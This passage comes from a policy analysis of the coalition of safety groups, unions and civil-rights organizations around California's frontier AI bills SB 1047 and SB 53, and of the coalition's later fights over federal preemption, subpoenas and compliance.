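| Delete the pricing rules | Done | Absent |
| Delete customer checks by cloud companies | Not done | Absent |
| Remove contractors from the whistleblower rules | Not done | Done |
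| Allow 15 days to report an incident, up from 72 hours | Not done | Done, except in emergencies |
| Before any harm, police mainly honesty and publication | Partly done; courts could still order changes | Largely done |
| Make developers share liability if a poor safety plan contributes to a catastrophe | Done | Absent |

The simplest explanation for Anthropic's support is that nearly all of its objections no longer applied by 2025. The bill had changed much more than the company's position had. SB 53 also required little new work from Anthropic because, by its own account, it already published a safety policy and reports on its models. Anthropic said it wanted a law because competition could otherwise push companies to cut back their safety programs. Preventing that benefits the public and also protects Anthropic from rivals that spend less on safety.

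The last row does not fit this explanation. In August 2024 Amodei had named three essential elements of a good law, including a hard incentive to make safety plans effective, such as liability for catastrophes. He warned that with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. SB 53 goes a little beyond transparency, because the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. But a company can still write a weak framework and follow it. Anthropic therefore accepted a law that mostly lacked one of the elements it had called essential.

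The other partners lost provisions in gaining Anthropic's support. In 2024 the company had listed the pricing rules and some of the "labor law provisions" among the parts of SB 1047 that it thought had no major benefit for reducing catastrophic risk. When it backed SB 53, the bill contained neither the pricing rules nor the protection for contractors. Anthropic had not asked for CalCompute's removal, and CalCompute stayed in the bill. Wiener probably had several reasons for each cut, but the provisions that mattered most to workers and startups were easy to give up in a bill about catastrophic risk.

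### Discrimination, jobs and surveillance

SB 53 imposes no requirements concerning discrimination, job loss or surveillance. The committee staff who analyzed it in September 2025 listed bias, deepfakes, privacy violations and displaced workers among the risks that had already had "real-world impacts", and described loss of control and large-scale malicious use as less established. SB 53 deals only with the less established risks. This supports the distraction argument's claim about priorities, but it does not show that SB 53 kept any other bill from passing.

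SB 53 comes closest to addressing jobs by requiring the CalCompute report to analyze California's technology workforce and recommend "equitable pathways" to strengthen it. Privacy advocates gained on surveillance because SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's record-keeping rule for cloud companies, which EFF had opposed.

Legislators have since taken up job losses separately. In July 2026, California Assembly staff analyzing SB 951, a bill on notice of technological displacement, wrote that policymakers still lacked reliable data on when and how AI contributes to layoffs. SB 53's reports will not supply those data because the law does not require developers to report a model's effect on employment.

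## Whether safety groups backed labor and civil-rights bills in return

SB 53 left discrimination, job loss and surveillance to other bills. Unions and civil-rights groups were campaigning for several of those other bills while Wiener's bills moved through the legislature, and safety groups could have returned the support they had received by registering their support for them. The available registers list Economic Security California Action as a supporter of two of the bills, both on discrimination, but list neither the safety groups nor Encode as supporters of any.

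### The six bills

In 2024, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, carried AB 2930, a bill on discrimination by software that makes or guides decisions about people. Companies would have had to check such software for bias before using it to decide on jobs, housing or loans, fix any reasonable risk they found, and tell the people affected. The Assembly passed the bill 50 to 14, but the Senate never voted on it. On 31 August, Senator Umberg had it moved to the inactive file, a list of bills that have been set aside (CalMatters, *AB 2930*, 2024).

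Bauer-Kahan tried again in 2025 with AB 1018, which SEIU California and TechEquity Action sponsored. The bill would have required developers to assess their systems every year and given people the right to correct the data used about them and to appeal a decision (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *AB 1018*, 2025). Bauer-Kahan paused the bill in September 2025 and narrowed it in August 2026. It was waiting for a Senate vote on 30 August. The bill missed the end-of-session deadline and is dead, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*.

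SB 7, by Senator Jerry McNerney, covered only the workplace. It would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire workers, or to "deactivate" gig workers by closing their accounts, and it would have required employers to tell workers which systems they used. Newsom vetoed it in 2025. McNerney followed in 2026 with SB 947, which dropped the advance notice and the rules on job applicants but kept human review of firing and discipline. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) announced. The Federation had sponsored SB 7 and co-sponsored SB 947 with the Teamsters.

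The other two bills protect performers from digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of their voices or likenesses. Under AB 2602, performers are not bound by a contract clause that allows a replica to do their work if the clause does not properly describe the intended uses and they had neither a lawyer nor a union to represent them. AB 1836 requires the estate's consent to use a replica of a dead performer. Newsom signed both bills at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters on 17 September 2024.

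### Who registered

The table compares positions on four of the six bills with positions on SB 53. A dash means the organization is not on that list.

| Organization | AB 2930, April 2024 | AB 2930, July 2024 | AB 1018, September 2025 | SB 7, September 2025 | SB 947, June 2026 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Encode | – | – | – | – | – | Sponsor |
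| Secure AI Project | – | – | – | – | – | Sponsor |
| Future of Life Institute | – | – | – | – | – | Support |
| Economic Security California Action | Support if amended | Support | Support | – | – | Sponsor |
| SEIU California | Support if amended | – | Sponsor | Support | – | Support |
| California Federation of Labor Unions | – | – | Support | Sponsor | Sponsor | Support |
| Iron Workers | – | – | – | – | – | Support |
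| TechEquity | Support if amended | Support | Sponsor | Support | Support | Support |
| Oakland Privacy | Support if amended | – | Support | – | Support | Support |
| Common Sense Media | – | – | Support | – | – | Support |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Oppose | Oppose | – | – | Support | – |

The replica bills are a poor test of reciprocity because a safety group's support would have made little difference, so the table omits them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2602* records no timely opposition to that bill, and SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator told Michigan Public (2024) that both parties supported it and the film studios' trade association did not oppose it. It is unclear whether any of the first five groups registered a position on the replica bills.

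The four bills in the table needed help. Dozens of business groups opposed AB 1018 and SB 7, as did hospitals and counties. The courts' governing body and the University of California also opposed AB 1018. No organization that works mainly on catastrophic risk is among the 57 supporters of AB 1018, the 55 supporters of SB 7 listed in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7* (2025), or the 31 supporters of SB 947 listed in the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026). No such organization opposed the bills either.

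Economic Security California Action was the partner that gave these bills the most support, but it did not back all of them. It was involved in AB 2930 from early on, signing a March 2024 letter with SEIU California, the California Nurses Association and 12 other groups that wanted a stronger bill (Consumer Reports, 2024). By July it fully supported the bill, and the next year it supported AB 1018. It does not appear on the register for either bill about managing workers.

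The registers for AB 1018 and SB 53 are the best pair to compare because they are only three days apart. At least six organizations supported both bills: SEIU California, the Federation, TechEquity, Oakland Privacy, Common Sense Media and Economic Security California Action. All six had worked on other issues before taking up AI. The safety groups supported SB 53 but not AB 1018.

The bills' opponents overlapped much more. Eight of the nine trade associations that opposed SB 53 in September 2025, outright or unless amended, also opposed AB 1018, and the ninth, the Insights Association, opposed SB 7. The more ambitious "address both" reply is right that the two causes have opponents in common, but this did not lead the safety groups to help with the labor and civil-rights bills.

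Wiener voted for his partners' bills AB 1018 and SB 7 in the Senate Judiciary Committee, and for SB 7 again on the Senate floor. But every Democrat on the committee voted the same way, so his votes are weak evidence of a bargain.

### Why the safety groups may have stayed away

An empty cell in the table can have causes other than indifference to the bill. SEIU California is missing from the SB 947 register, but it sponsored AB 1018 and supported SB 7, and a service workers' union is unlikely to be indifferent to software that fires people. The Iron Workers are on none of these lists. The Senate's July 2024 list for AB 2930 also left out conditional positions. Senate staff described the nurses' association as "support if amended" in their comments but did not list it. A single absence is therefore weak evidence, but the absence of four organizations from all five registers is harder to attribute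 to chance.

Several innocent explanations are plausible:

- **Staff.** A small group may have one lobbyist in Sacramento, or none outside the weeks when its own bill is moving. The Secure AI Project is also too new for its absence in 2024 to mean much.
- **Mission.** An organization set up to prevent catastrophes may have no expertise in hiring software, and its board may not want it to take positions on the subject.
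- **Money.** Federal tax law limits how much a charity can spend on lobbying, and donors who give for one purpose may object to another.
- **No request.** No union or civil-rights group appears to have publicly asked safety groups for help with these bills, or complained of not getting it.

These explanations fit some groups better than others. Tax limits are a weak explanation for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, because advocacy arms like it can lobby much more freely than charities. Limited staff time explains why a group did not testify or negotiate amendments, but not why it did not sign a coalition letter, which takes perhaps an hour.

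A narrow mission is a weaker explanation for Encode than for the other groups, because Encode began by opposing a kind of bail software that AB 1018 might have covered. Legislative staff reported a fear that courts could lose all their pretrial risk assessment tools because developers would not meet the bill's requirements. AB 1018 was the bill closest to Encode's original cause, but Encode was not on its register in the same month that it was sponsoring SB 53. Encode's priorities seem to have shifted, although the six bills examined here don't cover deepfakes or child safety, where a youth group would be a more natural partner.

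The safety groups may also have had a tactical reason not to back the labor and civil-rights bills. In 2024 the two causes had about equal support in the Assembly, with 50 votes for AB 2930 and 48 for SB 1047. By 2025 SB 53 was well ahead, passing 59 to 7, while SB 7 passed 45 to 17 and AB 1018 passed 50 to 16. Joining a fight with hospitals, employers and county governments could have lost the safety groups the support of moderate legislators and a cautious governor. Holding back for that reason would have been sensible for SB 53 but bad for the alliance, though there is no direct evidence that anyone reasoned this way.

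Safety groups may also have owed nothing, since none of the unions and women's groups that explained their support for the frontier bills described it as part of a trade. The comparison shows only that safety groups accepted public support from labor and civil-rights groups and did not return it on these four bills. That counts against the "address both" reply, according to which they would have returned it. They could still have helped in private, by calling a legislator or sharing research, and no register would show it.

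### How far unions went outside their own field

Unions did little on the safety groups' issues either. About 22 union bodies supported SB 7, the workplace bill, on the register of 11 September 2025. Only two of them, SEIU California and the California Federation of Labor Unions, appear on the SB 53 register of the same day. The Teamsters, the nurses, the machinists and the communications workers all backed SB 7 but are not on the SB 53 register. Most unions seem to have treated frontier models as somebody else's issue, much as most safety groups treated workplace software.

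Still, five union bodies publicly backed at least one of the two frontier AI bills. Of these, SAG-AFTRA moved furthest from its usual issues when it wrote to Newsom about SB 1047.

AB 1018 falls between these cases because it covered hiring as well as housing, credit and health care. Nine of its 57 supporters were union bodies, including ones for firefighters, teachers, dockworkers and musicians. Its supporters' letter cited lending models that were twice as likely to reject Black applicants as white applicants with the same finances. A union can sign such a letter even if its members have no direct stake in the issue, but lending discrimination is closer to ordinary union work than a model that helps make a pathogen. The unions were more willing than the safety groups to support bills outside their field, though those bills were usually still close to it.

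### Present-harm advocates also disagreed with each other

A safety group that wanted to help with AB 2930 would have had to choose sides among the groups it was trying to help. An April 2024 California Assembly committee analysis listed EFF as opposing the bill, Microsoft and the software company Workday as supporting it, and a large group of unions and consumer advocates as in between. EFF objected that the bill offered a "one-size-fits all" answer to a problem that depends heavily on context.

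The groups in between thought the bill was too weak. They feared that a company could avoid it by having a person rubber-stamp the software's recommendations, and they wanted independent auditors. They also asked Bauer-Kahan to remove the management of existing workers from the bill, because workplace software can cause harm unrelated to discrimination and because other laws already applied. The legislature took up worker management separately the next year in SB 7.

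Bauer-Kahan's amendments won over some of these groups, but the disagreement continued. By July, Consumer Reports, Economic Security California Action and the Greenlining Institute, which works on racial and economic justice, supported the bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930* (2024). ACLU California Action, EFF and Google opposed it. The nurses still wanted the bill to exclude software used on existing employees.

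AB 412, a 2025 bill, divided them again. It would require generative AI developers to keep records of the copyrighted works they train on and to answer copyright owners who ask whether their work is included. SAG-AFTRA co-sponsored it because performers and other artists want to know who is using their work. EFF opposed it, arguing that small developers could not manage the record-keeping and that the largest companies would face less competition. The bill stalled in the Senate that year.

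SAG-AFTRA and EFF divided over AB 412 much as they had over SB 1047, although AB 412 does not concern catastrophic risk. SAG-AFTRA wanted duties placed on developers, and EFF worried about how those duties would affect small developers and openness. EFF does not oppose all rules on AI. In 2026 it supported SB 947, which regulates how employers use software and places no duties on developers. Groups focused on present harms therefore disagree among themselves about burdens on developers, and SB 1047 did not create that disagreement.

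### Whether the frontier bills crowded out the others

Registers cannot show whether one bill took time or political capital from another. If the distraction argument is right about California, there should be some evidence of it elsewhere, such as a legislator who ran out of time, a governor who traded one bill for another, or an advocate who complained.

AB 2930 is the most likely case, because it died in the same week that the legislature passed SB 1047. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Senate Third Reading Packet* (2024) lists about 80 measures before the Senate on 31 August, the day Umberg set AB 2930 aside, and SB 1047 is not among them. If AB 2930 lost out on floor time that day, it lost out to bills on subjects other than frontier models. The Senate passed AB 1836, the bill on dead performers, from the same list. Bauer-Kahan had amended AB 2930 only three days earlier,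 which suggests that she was still negotiating. No public explanation of why AB 2930 died seems to mention SB 1047.

In 2025 the legislature passed SB 7 and SB 53 within days of each other, so passing one did not prevent it from passing the other. It is fairly well documented that AB 1018 stalled because of its projected cost. Legislative staff thought it might cost local agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and the courts and state agencies similar amounts. The University of California's health system expected to pay $42 million at the start and about $24 million a year after that. However, CalMatters (2025) reported that the state's own technology department had found no state agency using high-risk automated systems, which casts doubt on the estimate for state agencies.

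Supporters of AB 1018 blamed industry for its delay. In the Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025), Samantha Gordon of TechEquity pointed to "massive industry opposition", while Bauer-Kahan said the delay was about getting the bill right. TechEquity also supported SB 53, so it was well placed to notice if one campaign was hurting the other. But it may have kept quiet to protect its allies, and coalitions don't usually air their grievances in public statements.

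On 5 September 2025, legislators amended both AB 1018 and SB 53. The changes to AB 1018 exempted generative AI systems, a category that includes the models SB 53 covers. A legislator might have reasoned that SB 53 was already dealing with generative AI, though staff described the exemption only as one of several changes that narrowed the bill. If so, SB 53 partly crowded out AB 1018, because a chatbot can be used to screen job applicants and SB 53 has no rule about that use. Both bills lost provisions that day, as SB 1047 and AB 2930 had in 2024, which again suggests pressure from shared opponents.

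That autumn, Newsom signed SB 53, the bill on catastrophic risk, and vetoed SB 7, the one on workplace software. The California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026) quotes his veto message, which called SB 7's restrictions "overly broad" and gave its limits on using customer ratings as an example. He also wanted to see how new privacy regulations worked before adding a law. The quoted passages do not mention SB 53. Signing one bill and vetoing the other could suggest a bargain, but his objections are specific and match what employers had been saying. They do not prove there was no bargain, since governors do not have to disclose one.

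The Transparency Coalition's founders had warned that legislators would ignore AI after passing a weak law on catastrophic risk. The next year's legislation is better evidence because it tests that warning, and it shows that legislators had plainly not lost interest. A year after SB 53 became law, Newsom signed SB 947 together with bills on layoffs caused by AI, surveillance in workplace bathrooms, software that reads workers' emotions, and AI in clinical decisions. The layoffs bill, SB 951, also requires a state study of AI's effect on hiring, which begins to fill the gap in data that SB 53 left.

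AB 1018 is the exception. It died in 2026 even after Bauer-Kahan narrowed it. In August, the Orange County Business Council (OCBC, 2026) acknowledged that the new version was more targeted but still opposed it because it would add to businesses' existing rules. The civil-rights bill has failed under two names in three years, once when the frontier bill also failed and once when the frontier bill succeeded. This suggests that its fate did not depend much on Wiener's bills.

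Unions won their 2026 laws through their own political leverage. In *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, Johnson (2026) reports that labor leaders had told the governor his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven, giving the unions most of what they wanted without safety groups' help. Safety groups could have added their names to the bills, but they had no endorsement of comparable value to offer.

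## Whether the alliance lasted after SB 53 became law

When Newsom signed SB 53, some of its opponents were already looking to Congress. Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called recent talks about a federal AI standard "an encouraging step forward" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). A federal law could preempt SB 53, either overriding it or barring California from enforcing it. Depending on how Congress wrote it, the law could also override state rules on hiring software, deepfakes and chatbots, so both safety groups and present-harm advocates had something to lose.

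### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025, before SB 53 became law, a House committee approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local laws about AI models and automated decision systems. Within a week, 141 organizations signed a letter to Congress opposing the ban, which the National Consumer Law Center published as *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington group that campaigns on AI safety, signed alongside SEIU, the National Organization for Women, Common Sense Media, TechEquity and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights.

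Some of the signatories had been on different sides of SB 1047 in 2024. Mozilla had asked Newsom to pursue alternatives to the bill, which Encode had sponsored. Data & Society and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which study present harms, were not among its registered supporters or opponents. The signatories said they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about other parts of the budget package but were united against the ban.

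Their letter was mostly about harms that AI already causes, such as chatbots that encourage children to hurt themselves and biased health care decisions. It mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons once, at the end of a list. Encode made a similar case in its own statement, in which its vice president, Adam Billen, warned that Americans would lose protection from deepfake pornography and AI-driven fraud.

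Unions and civil-rights groups also sent their own letters. Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025) reported that the Leadership Conference led a letter from more than 50 civil-rights organizations. The AFL-CIO, which had not signed the joint letter, sent its own with 32 national labor organizations, according to NYC CLC's *Unions Urge Senators to Remove Ban on State-Level AI Accountability Laws*. In that letter (AFL-CIO, 2025), they called the ban one of many reasons to oppose the whole budget bill, so a safety group trying to win over Republicans would probably not have signed it.

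The AFL-CIO also rejected a compromise by Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz that would have cut the ban to five years, telling senators on 30 June that it was "dangerously worse" than the original. The Senate voted 99 to 1 the next day to remove the ban.

Supporters of preemption kept trying. When the Trump administration was reported to be including preemption in its AI Action Plan, a coalition told the president that there was "no acceptable version of an AI moratorium" (Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025)). In November, AFL-CIO president Shuler (2025) opposed a similar provision in the annual defense bill, and Congress left it out. In December, Trump issued an executive order meant to block state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC, another signatory of the May letter, has contested every federal preemption move since, according to Broadband Breakfast's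 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

Opposing the same ban is only modest evidence of cooperation. The ban threatened laws that each signatory cared about, so an organization could sign without caring about the others' causes, and signing a letter takes little effort. The May letter does show that these groups were still willing to appear together after the quarrel over SB 1047. The alliance faced a harder test in 2026, when two members of Congress made an offer that would reward one partner for abandoning the others.

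### The federal offer of 2026

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It offered safety groups some of what Wiener had cut from SB 53. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), large developers would have to hire a licensed outside body to check their compliance twice a year, and fines could reach $1 million a day. Whistleblower protection would cover contractors. The draft offered labor much less: a research hub on AI's effects on work and better data on layoffs.

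In exchange, states could not regulate AI model development for three years. Trahan's office said the act would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The act would also preempt a California law on disclosing training data, a cause the voice actors' association had promoted together with SB 1047.

The draft spared state laws on how people use AI, but its critics doubted that courts could separate use from development. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter dated 18 June, argued that a company can keep a model from explaining how to build a bioweapon, or an algorithm from denying loans because of race, only by training it differently. A state rule against either behavior could therefore count as a rule about development. The letter added that even a weak legal challenge might deter a state attorney general with a small budget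 from bringing a case.

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who works on AI safety, reached a similar conclusion from court decisions. Bullock (2026) explains in *Congress Should Do Something* that the Supreme Court once rejected a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which the state had no power to do. He expected judges to look at the practical effect of AI laws in the same way. He thought the draft would almost certainly preempt a Colorado law on automated decisions and some of California's privacy rules, and might preempt many states' laws on child safety and chatbots.

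The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and the flight attendants' union gave the draft a "hard no" and called it a giveaway to the AI industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Two safety groups also opposed it, though they stood to gain the most. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and supported the audits, but said it did not justify overriding the states.

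The Alliance for Secure AI was the only one of those two groups to sign the June letter. The many other signers included the unions SEIU, the American Federation of Teachers and the Communications Workers of America, as well as the AI Now Institute. ARI, Encode, the Secure AI Project, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute are not on the list. Encode does not appear to have taken a public position on the draft, so its absence could reflect interest in a deal, a wish to keep negotiating or a lack of time.

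By September all five had taken a clearer position, at least on paper. They signed a letter asking the Senate for binding federal safety standards and mandatory independent audits (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They also asked Congress to let states go further and not to eliminate strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards".

Bullock thought that an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community would support the draft or stay neutral if it clearly replaced only the three state frontier laws. This is one lawyer's estimate, not a survey result. He called replacing those laws with a federal one "a very reasonable compromise" because federal agencies can write detailed rules for auditors in a way that states cannot. He also expected child-safety advocates to soften their opposition, so AI safety groups might not be the only ones to leave the alliance.

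A narrow swap would leave laws on workplace software and discrimination alone, so unions would lose little directly, but they would lose allies with a reason to fight the next attempt at preemption. The opposition stayed together because the 2026 draft was broad, and a better-drafted bill would be a harder test of the alliance.

### Joint letters on each other's issues

The groups also wrote together on subjects other than preemption. In spring 2026 the AFL-CIO's technology institute, the Economic Policy Institute and two other groups organized a letter asking Congress to put workers at the center of federal AI legislation. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers in federal AI legislation* (2026) lists Encode and ARI among the signatories. The Future of Life Institute added its name after the letter went to Congress. The letter covers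 discrimination, workplace surveillance and economic security but does not mention catastrophic risk.

The letter is the best evidence so far that safety groups returned labor's support. They had not registered support for any of the contested California bills on workplace software and discrimination in 2024, 2025 or 2026. But the letter committed them to less than supporting a bill would have, because it endorsed no particular bill and opposed preemption, which they had their own reasons to fight.

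The September letter made the strongest claim about catastrophic risk, saying that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Cause all signed it, although none of them works mainly on catastrophic risk. No union signed. In the letters about SB 53 a year earlier, children's groups had mentioned catastrophe only when describing what the bill required.

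The table shows who signed each of the four letters.

| Organization | Against the moratorium, May 2025 | For worker protections, spring 2026 | Against the draft act, June 2026 | For binding safety standards, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute | – | Added later | – | Yes |
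| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | – | – | – | Yes |
| Secure AI Project | – | – | – | Yes |
| Alliance for Secure AI | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Economic Security Project Action | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| SEIU | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| American Federation of Teachers | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| AFL-CIO | Separate letter | Yes | – | – |
| Leadership Conference | Yes, and a separate letter | Yes | – | – |
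| Data & Society | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Common Sense Media | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Public Citizen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Public Citizen, a consumer group, is the only organization in the table that signed all four letters. Economic Security Project Action, the national counterpart of the group that co-sponsored both California bills, signed three, as did Encode, ARI, SEIU, the teachers' union, Common Sense Media and Data & Society. The two groups that had sponsored a California frontier bill and worked only on AI safety, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Secure AI Project, signed only the letter on safety standards. SAG-AFTRA, which had gone furthest outside its field to support SB 1047, signed none, though it may have joined the AFL-CIO's separate letter.

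### New York and Illinois

Two more states passed frontier AI laws after California. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), while SB 53 normally allows 15 days. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

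Safety groups therefore recovered in Illinois the audits they had lost in California, but the gain may be smaller than it looks. Bullock noted that the developer pays its own auditor, who needs only "demonstrated competence" and must follow generally accepted standards in a very young field. He expected auditors to compete for customers by causing them little trouble. Illinois gave its agencies no explicit power to write stricter rules. New York's Department of Financial Services has some power to make rules, but Bullock doubted that a state financial regulator could police Californian software companies closely.

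The audits and deadlines in the two laws show what safety groups gained, but not whether California's mix of unions, parents' groups and safety groups formed again to win them. Later statements offer a little indirect evidence. In the June 2026 letter, which named the RAISE Act and SB 315, SEIU, the teachers' union and the communications workers defended the states' power to keep such laws. However, defending a law against Congress takes less commitment than campaigning for it in Albany or Springfield. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who carried the RAISE Act, signed the safety groups' September letter as an individual.

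Safety advocates have also claimed other groups' victories as part of the same cause. *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), a Fortune opinion article from the Alliance for Secure AI, praised SB 53 together with a New York law that makes advertisers disclose AI-generated performers. Performers have an interest in that law, which is unrelated to catastrophic risk.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while the legislature was still considering SB 53, OpenAI subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a member of the coalition supporting the bill. A sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena as Calvin and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode itself, which had three full-time employees. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the company asked for all of Calvin's private communications about SB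 53.

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, received similar demands. He said they amounted to a request for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organization and former employee his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

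OpenAI tied the subpoenas to its lawsuit with Elon Musk, who was challenging its change from a nonprofit structure and owned a competing AI company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that Encode had supported Musk in the case and had not fully disclosed its funding. He said that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with a commercial rival, and that subpoenas were a normal way to gather information. Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode and had nothing to do with SB 53. Encode refused to hand over any documents, and by October it had heard nothing more.

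Kwon's explanation accounts reasonably well for the questions about money and Musk, since Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, but less well for the request about the bill. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* describes a demand for everything concerning SB 53 or its "potential impact on OpenAI". OpenAI might have suspected that Musk, who had supported SB 1047, was also behind SB 53, but the company was itself lobbying on SB 53 at the time. It had urged Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed certain federal or international agreements, which Calvin thought could exempt OpenAI from much of the law. Whatever its intent, OpenAI was demanding the private messages of a campaign it opposed, including those with the campaign's allies.

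No union appears to have commented publicly on the subpoenas. Those who spoke up for Encode included AI safety researchers, former OpenAI employees and OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, who wrote that "this doesn't seem great". The silence of Encode's partners is weak evidence of indifference, because Calvin himself kept fairly quiet until Newsom had signed the bill. He told Goldman that he did not want the story to become a fight between Encode and OpenAI while the bill was being negotiated.

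Civil-rights and labor advocates also helped organize Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organizations that wanted the company's charitable assets to keep serving the public as it restructured, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. Encode, a safety group, criticized the restructuring too. As with preemption, present-harm advocates and the safety group opposed OpenAI for partly different reasons.

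### Who watches compliance with SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law by failing to follow its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. In Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026), the company replied that the framework's extra safeguards applied only to models that could work autonomously over long periods, and that this model had not shown that ability. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure the ability and relied on substitute tests. Calvin publicly disputed the company's reading.

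The case shows how much SB 53 depends on each company's wording. A developer writes the framework, decides how to interpret it and runs the tests, and no independent auditor has to check the result. Some companies promise very little. Bullock cites Musk's xAI, which in his view complies by publishing a "barebones" framework.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists two state reports due by 1 January 2027: one from the Office of Emergency Services on safety incidents and one from the Attorney General on whistleblowers. Both will combine and anonymize the cases, so outsiders may not learn which company was involved. The law also exempts the individual reports behind these summaries from public-records requests.

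It is unclear whether any union takes part in this monitoring. The law gives unions no special role in it, but anyone may report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. A union with members inside a developer could also tell staff about their rights and support those who speak up. The Alphabet Workers Union, which organizes at Google's parent company and signed the May 2025 letter on preemption, would be an obvious candidate, but most of its members would fall outside SB 53's narrow whistleblower protection and have to rely on older laws.

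### Strains over Anthropic

Anthropic was the only frontier developer to support SB 53, but by late 2026 it was dividing the safety side of the alliance. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm had sponsored SB 1047, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the signatories accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also objected that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development in February 2026. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Max Tegmark signed; he leads the Future of Life Institute, which had been listed with Anthropic as a supporter of SB 53. Accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, also signed, so the signatories did not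 agree on what Anthropic should do instead. It is unclear whether any labor or civil-rights leader signed. The complaint about the pause commitments also points to a limit of SB 53, which Anthropic and its critics had supported together. The law lets a developer weaken its safety framework as long as it publishes and explains the change.

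## Arguments and survey evidence on a broad alliance

Safety advocates were arguing about which allies to choose long before some of them turned against Anthropic. After the veto of SB 1047, Rob Wiblin, a host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, which is close to effective altruism, asked on X whether people worried about existential risk from AI (human extinction or something comparably final) should join a "popular front". In the 1930s that term meant an alliance of communists, socialists and liberals against fascism. Wiblin's alliance would campaign for one large AI bill that kept the contents of SB 1047 and added rules to address the concerns of unions and actors, as well as disinformation, AI ethics and current safety problems.

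### The "popular front" and the narrow path

Dean Ball quoted Wiblin's question in Hyperdimensional and argued against a broad alliance. He expected that a bill written with unions and ethics researchers would regulate the uses of AI and require a disclosure form or impact assessment for every "high stakes" decision. He wrote that policymakers stretch that term to cover practically everything valuable, and that government then documents uses of AI whether or not they matter. As an example, he cited California's state contractors, who already have to document how they use generative AI.

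Ball also liked the safety movement as it was. He described its members as pro-science, optimistic about technology and skeptical of massive state intervention. He feared that an "unholy alliance" with people who simply dislike AI would turn it into "just another generic left-wing cause", though he admitted the strategy might work. He proposed instead splitting SB 1047 into pieces such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency, and bet that serious effort on any one of them would produce something sensible.

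His complaint about paperwork will persuade only people who already doubt that government should regulate how AI is used. A union that wants rules on software that fires workers would see those rules as the purpose of the alliance.

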